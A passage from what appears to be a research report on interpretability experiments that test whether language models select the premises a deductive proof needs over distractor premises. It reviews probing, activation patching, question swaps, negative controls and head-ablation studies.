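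Several recent probing studies are relevant but don't measure the effect of harder distractors. On PrOntoQA, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes to read the final truth value. Such a probe could show that the model has the answer but not where it came from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that when examples of different kinds of reasoning come from different datasets, a probe can separate them by vocabulary and formatting. The same can happen within one deduction problem if the needed premises come from a template and the distractors come from a language model.

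None of these studies compares types of distractor on deduction problems. A suitable experiment would put four needed premises and four distractors in every context and change only the type of distractor. Because the ratio is fixed, rarity couldn't affect the score. The experimenter would place the question before the premises, train a probe on problems with four D1 rules, and test it on problems with the matched chain.

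A probe that had learned only whether a premise shares words with other premises would have an AUROC near 1 on D1 and near 0.5 on the matched chain. A probe that had learned something closer to the proof should do well on both. A low score on the matched chain would be harder to interpret, since D1 might have given the probe no reason to learn anything beyond word overlap. Training a second probe on the matched chain would show whether better information was available. Probing a version of the model with random weights, as in MechanisticProbe, would reveal cues that come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

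Even a probe that passes these tests can't show that the model relies on the right premises. *EXCISE* (2026), a study of medical questions, measures how well the vector for each sentence in a patient's case fits the vector for the rest of the case. On questions where an added distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence 78% to 93% of the time. The vectors contained enough information to pick out the irrelevant sentence, even though that sentence changed the model's answer.

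## Which designs let an intervention show that a premise was selected?

To show that a model selected a premise, an experimenter has to change the premise and check that the answer changes accordingly. But a needed premise and a distractor are usually different sentences, so if the answer changes with one and not the other, the cause could be their wording or position. The best designs avoid this problem by using the same sentence as a needed premise in one run and a distractor in another.

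### Asking about Sam instead of Rex

The mirror chain makes this easy. Suppose the context contains only Rex's proof and D5:

> Rex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a vumpus. Every vumpus is bright.
>
> Sam is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a lempus. Every lempus is a jompus. Every jompus is not bright.

The answer to "Is Rex bright?" is "yes", and the answer to "Is Sam bright?" is "no". The two prompts differ by one word, but the four premises needed to answer the first question are distractors for the second, and the other four change from distractors to needed premises.

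If the question comes after the premises, the vectors at the premises are the same whether the question is about Rex or Sam, so patching them does nothing. The experimenter has to patch at the name in the question or later. If the question comes first, the premise vectors can differ, and the experimenter can test one premise at a time. For example, the experimenter could ask about Rex but copy in the vectors at "every vumpus is bright" from the run about Sam. The words of that premise are the same in both runs, so if the score for "yes" falls, the model must have stored something about the question there and relied on it.

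When the question comes last in the prompt, a patch can change the answer without showing that the model selected a premise. Suppose we copy the vector at the last token of the prompt from the run about Sam into the run about Rex, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". In a middle layer, that vector might encode which chain of rules the answer depends on. But in an early layer it might encode only the name "Sam", and in a late layer only the finished answer "no".

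We can separate these possibilities by taking the vector from a different run. The table shows the answers we predict from the design for the patched model. The run that receives the vector always uses the original context and the question about Rex.

| Context that supplies the vector | Question there | Answer there | If the vector carries the name | If it carries the chain | If it carries the answer |
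|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sam | no | no | no | no |
| "Bright" and "not bright" swapped | Sam | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rex and Sam swapped in the two facts | Sam | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both swaps | Rex | yes | yes | no | yes |

The last row is the most useful. Both runs ask about Rex and both have the answer "yes", but in the supplying run Rex is a zumpus and every jompus is bright. If the patched model answers "no", the vector must have made it use the rule "every jompus is not bright", which wasn't needed to answer the question before the patch. A "yes" is less informative, because the patched layer might be too early or too late.

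Both unpatched answers are "yes", so the denominator of the fraction used earlier to score patches would be close to zero. We can instead compare the patched run with the model's answer about Sam in the original context. If d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the fraction (d_Rex − d_patched) / (d_Rex − d_Sam) is 0 if the patch leaves d unchanged and 1 if it changes d to its value when the question is about Sam.

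This would show that the model selected a chain, but not that it did so by reasoning. A model that uses component matching, looking only for the brightness rule in Rex's cluster, would also pass.

### Edits that should change nothing

An experimenter also needs a *negative control*, here an edit to a distractor, which should not change the answer. With the mirror chain, the same edit can be the control for one question and the test for the other. The edits below reverse a rule, so they don't change any word counts.

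| Edit | Is Rex bright? | Is Sam bright? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no |
| "Every tumpus is a vumpus" becomes "every vumpus is a tumpus" | unknown | no |
| "Every lempus is a jompus" becomes "every jompus is a lempus" | yes | unknown |

Within a row, a model that selects premises should change only the answer that needs the edited rule, while a model that reacts to any odd-looking rule would change both answers. Clark and colleagues' deletion test, by contrast, had to compare different sentences.

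Changing "every jompus is not bright" to "every jompus is bright" would make the two brightness rules agree, so polarity copying would answer both questions correctly.

The control should compare the model's probabilities as well as its answers. If an edit to Sam's chain lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 60%, the model still answers correctly, but the chain affects it. The same comparison can also be made inside the model by copying the vectors at the two reversed nouns from the edited run into the original run.

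To rule out component matching as well, we can replace D5 with the matched chain:

> Rex is a gorpus. Every lorpus is a gorpus. Every lorpus is a shumpus. Every shumpus is not bright.

Reversing both "every wumpus is a tumpus" and "every lorpus is a gorpus" changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The question and the words stay the same, and so do the links between premises if you ignore their direction. None of the four shortcuts in the earlier table can distinguish the two versions. The designer has to reverse both rules, because reversing only the second would make Rex both bright and not bright. As before, the designer should vary which rules are reversed.

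### Changing the question in Gemma and Mistral

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) used a question swap on pretrained language models. Each problem has two separate rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and a truth value for each of A, B and D. The prompt includes a few solved examples, from which the model learns to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact.

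If A and D are true and B is false, a proof about C should start with "A" and a proof about E with "D". The model's first word therefore shows which fact it chose, which a yes/no answer would not. D is always true in the test problems because, if it were false, a model could find the right fact for C by picking the only true one, without using the rules.

Hong and colleagues ran each problem with both questions and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other. The heads that pushed the model towards the other question's first word fell into four families. The table gives average attention weights for one head of each family in Gemma 2 9B.

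| Family | Where the heads attend | Attention there |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | from the letter in the question to the conclusion of the rule about it | over 85% |
| Rule-moving | from the end of the prompt to the letter in the question | about 50% |
| Fact-processing | from the end of the prompt to the right fact | about 60% |
| Decision | from the end of the prompt to the letter that starts the proof | about 80% |

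The decision head's figure covers only problems the model got right. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B had the same four families of heads, and Gemma 2 27B also had heads that responded to whether a rule contained "and" or "or".

A second experiment swapped the positions of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer, and copied the rule-locating heads' key vectors from the swapped prompt into the original one. This should make the heads attend to the wrong rule, and the model did become less accurate. Copying other heads' keys mostly had much less effect. This is good evidence that the rule-locating heads attend to the rule itself and not just to a fixed position.

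Hong and colleagues also tested whether 13 heads were enough on their own in Gemma 2 9B. They fixed all the other heads' outputs at the values for the wrong question and let only these 13 respond to the right one. The 13 heads scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means the model behaves normally and −1 means it fully favours the wrong question's first word. In Mistral 7B, a similar set scored 0.98.

They then removed each family from the set in turn and concluded that all four are critical. That conclusion is less clear for the fact-processing heads in Gemma. The score without them was 0.17, which is still 60% of the full set's effect when measured from −1.

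Hong and colleagues describe the models as lazy because the circuit mainly becomes active after the question. Their search couldn't have found much activity before the question, since the two runs are identical up to that point. They acknowledge that earlier layers may have processed the rules and facts considerably before this circuit begins.

### Finding the rule may need only word matching

In these problems, the letter in the question is the conclusion of only one rule, so when the question asks about C, an attention head can find the rule by looking for another C. A head that does this would produce the observed 85% of attention on the rule's conclusion. Swapping the rules' positions doesn't exclude this explanation, because the letter moves with the rule.

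Choosing the fact is a better test of selection because A and B both occur in the rule about C, so the model can't identify the needed fact by matching letters. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues swapped the truth values of A and B, which changes which fact is needed. In Mistral 7B, copying the keys that a group of four heads used at the facts moved the model about a third of the way towards the other fact. The group includes two of the fact-processing heads. This is causal evidence that the model chooses between two facts by their truth values, at least on one-step problems.

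One could test the choice of rule in the same way by adding a second rule for C, "F implies C", and keeping B false throughout. In one version, A is true and F is false, so the proof uses the first rule. In the other, A is false and F is true, so it uses the second. If the rule-locating head divides its attention evenly between the two Cs in both versions, it is only matching letters, and any selection happens later. If its attention shifts to whichever rule the proof uses, it does more than match letters.

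### Matching words backwards through a tree

Repeated word matching can still amount to a proof if the model does it in the right order. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, using a small transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. The model received the arrows of a 16-node tree in random order and had to give the path from the root to a specified goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

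The model works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, it copies the start of each arrow to the position of the arrow's end. Each later layer can then move from the current node to the start of the arrow that ends there. With six layers, the model can follow five arrows backwards before it writes a word. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this *deduction heads*. In Rex's proof, they would go from "bright" to "vumpus", then to "tumpus" and "wumpus".

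Their causal test, *causal scrubbing*, is stricter than a question swap. If layer 3's head carries only the node two arrows above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. So they took the output from a second tree that had this node in common but could differ elsewhere, and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

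L is the model's average error, and L_random is the error of a model that gives every node the same score. The result was close to 1 for paths of up to five arrows. This also works as a broad negative control, because all the distractor branches can change at once without affecting the model.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the resulting path segments. If that isn't enough, it checks which of the current node's children are dead ends. Scrubbing the last two heads on these longer paths made the model confidently wrong, so those heads must do something other than climb one arrow. An explanation that holds for short proofs may therefore fail for long ones.

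A tree has no backward forks, so all the wrong branches are like D3, "every tumpus is a dumpus". A stronger test would add backward forks like D4, "every grimpus is bright". A deduction head at "bright" would then find two rules with that conclusion, and might follow both until the grimpus branch reached a dead end. Patching in a middle layer could show that the model was processing D4 even though its answer didn't depend on it, so the negative control should measure both the answer and the intermediate computation.

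### Turning a distractor into a needed rule

In their study of deductive circuits, Nguyen and colleagues edited rules instead of changing the question. Their problems have 8 to 18 facts and rules, and the model writes out each step, naming the premises and the rule it uses. One edit turns an unused rule into one the proof needs.

In their example, the proof ends by applying "if V then N". The edit changes that rule's conclusion from N to K and replaces an unused rule, "if R and J then A", with "if V and B then N". The proof has already established V and B by that step, so the replacement rule gives N. After writing "V", the model should add "B" to its list of premises instead of closing the list.

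They then patched each head, copying its values from the original run into the edited one, and measured how far this restored the original choice. Patching at the edited rules identified heads that read the rules' conditions, and patching just before the model's choice identified heads that match those conditions to proved facts. They used three other edits to find heads with other roles, such as reading facts, selecting a premise and selecting a rule. The roles overlap considerably. In Llama 3.1 8B, three heads read facts, whole rules and rule conditions.

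This design meets the principle at the start of this section fairly well, since a rule in the same place goes from unused to needed. But the rule's wording and the rule it replaces also change, so either change could account for the effect. None of the four edits is a negative control, in which an unused premise changes but remains unused. Changing "if R and J then A" to "if R and J then N" would add such a control, since the rule still wouldn't apply.

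"Selecting a premise" also has a different meaning in these experiments. The model is supposed to copy a breadth-first search, which applies rules in a fixed order until it reaches the question. In one example, the question is about F, and the search applies "if L then J" although the proof of F doesn't use J. A head that helps with this step is helping the model choose a distractor. Studying premise selection in this report's sense would require separating the steps that are in the proof from those that aren't.

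#### Removing the heads

Next, Nguyen and colleagues set the outputs of the top heads for each role to zero. They used five heads per role in most models and eight in Microsoft's phi-4, or about 3% of all heads. On their own problems, the share of correct steps fell almost to zero in every model. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered that share far less.

With these heads removed, phi-4 scored 44.6% on PrOntoQA (guessing would give 50%) and 29.2% on ProofWriter (guessing would give 33%). The models still wrote text in the right format, but the reasoning was wrong. So the heads found on artificial problems also matter on these two standard datasets.

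The evidence that these heads are specific to deduction is weaker. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for one kind of step did about as much harm as removing random heads, but removing the heads for every kind of step did substantially more. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that the model also uses deductive heads to answer general questions. Some of these heads may instead have a more basic function, such as copying words from earlier in the prompt.

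The kind of error would help decide between these explanations. A model that had lost only its ability to select premises should still take valid steps, but more of them should be useless, like "Rex is a tumpus, so Rex is a dumpus". If it instead applies rules whose conditions it hasn't proved, or invents rules, the removed heads did something more basic than selection.

### Strengthening attention instead of removing it

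Researchers can also intervene to improve reasoning. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, used prompts in which every rule had a label, such as "Rule14". In selected attention heads, they increased attention from each label to the text of its own rule and blocked attention from the label to other rules.

The gains were small. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-32B rose from 79.67% to 82.50% (478 to 495 of 600 problems), OLMo-2 32B gained 2.5 points, and Phi-4 stayed at 76.33%. On PrOntoQA, where both Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 already scored above 99%, Qwen3-32B gained 0.2 points and Phi-4 lost 0.4. The paper reports that many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong rule.

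That is what one would expect, since the method treats needed and unneeded rules alike. It could help a model remember what Rule14 states, but not tell whether the proof needs it. The change also applied only while the model was reading the prompt. In a new problem, each label comes before its rule, and a left-to-right model can't attend to later text, so the strengthening seems to act only on the reasoning in the worked examples.

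With a known proof graph, one could strengthen the model's attention to the four premises that the answer needs and compare this with strengthening its attention to four distractors. If accuracy rises in the first case and falls in the second, the model's answer depends on where it attends. But this wouldn't show that the model selects premises by itself, because the experimenter chose which premises to strengthen attention to.

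### When every premise is needed

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how models process 11 kinds of logical expression. Their dataset, PropLogic-MI, contains 20,000 pairs of problems with opposite answers. In a typical problem, the model is given that A is true, B is false and C is defined as "not A or not B", and must work out whether C is true. Some problems have an intermediate step.

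The templates contain no irrelevant sentences, since every fact they state appears in the question's expression or in the intermediate step. Some of these facts still don't affect the answer. For example, "A and (A or B)" always has the same value as A, whatever B is. And if the question is about "C or D" and D is true, neither C nor the facts that determine C can change the answer.

In almost all pairs, the program changes only the truth values of the facts in the second problem, so that the answer changes too. When Chen and colleagues copied the vectors at these values from one run into the other, patches in the early layers restored the answer most. In the middle layers, the last word of the expression mattered most, and in the late layers, the last word of the question did. These results show where the model keeps the information and when it uses it, but not that it selected a premise,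 because a model that read every fact would give the same result.

On harder problems, the facts' own positions kept influencing the answer into the late layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that models keep drawing on these positions when they can't fully compress the facts into the information they pass towards the answer. A follow-up could add facts about unrelated letters and test whether only the needed facts still have this late influence.

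The existing data could also supply a partial negative control. In "A and (A or B)", changing B should not change the answer. The program never produces this comparison because it only makes pairs with opposite answers, but the comparison would be easy to add.

### Studying only the problems a model solves

Patching between two runs normally requires the model to answer correctly in both, because otherwise there is no correct difference to restore. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only such pairs, and they point out that their conclusions cover only successful reasoning. With the facts before the expression, this filter left 75.4% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B and 38.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

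Harder distractors lower accuracy, which shrinks the sample of pairs where the model gets both answers right. They also make the sample less representative, because lucky guesses make up a larger share of it. If a model solves a share s of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, it gets both answers right on a quarter of the guessed pairs, so the experimenter keeps s + (1 − s)/4 of all pairs.

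| Pairs really solved | Pairs kept | Lucky guesses among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 20% |
| 20% | 40.0% | 50% |

For PropLogic-MI, this calculation puts lucky guesses at about 11% of the sample for Qwen3-8B and 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are upper limits under the same assumptions, because a model that prefers one answer is less likely to guess both members of a pair correctly. Even so, the Llama sample could contain many pairs that the model answered correctly without reasoning.

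Keeping only the pairs that the model gets right can also bias the sample towards problems that shortcuts can solve. Suppose half the pairs use D2 as the distractor and half use D5, and the model relies entirely on word matching. It gets all the D2 pairs right and a quarter of the D5 pairs, so 80% of the kept pairs have D2. Patching would then reveal a mechanism that works well on these problems, and the experimenter might mistake it for premise selection because most of the D5 pairs that show otherwise would be missing.

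Comparisons between distractors face the same issue. If a circuit looks different with D1 and with the matched chain, the cause might be the distractors or a difference in which problems the model solved. The experimenter can rule out the second explanation by giving every problem each type of distractor in turn and comparing only the problems that the model solves with all of them. This leaves an even easier sample, so the experimenter should also report how many problems were lost. Asking for the first step of the proof, as Hong and colleagues do, can make lucky guesses rarer, because there are usually more than two possible first steps.

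The same kind of intervention can help explain failed problems. If a model answers that Rex is not bright when D5 is in the context, the experimenter can reverse "every lempus is a jompus" and run the problem again. This edit shouldn't affect a model that selects the right premises. If the answer changes to "yes", the model was relying on Sam's chain. If it stays "no", the error probably came from somewhere else, such as a misread rule in Rex's own proof.
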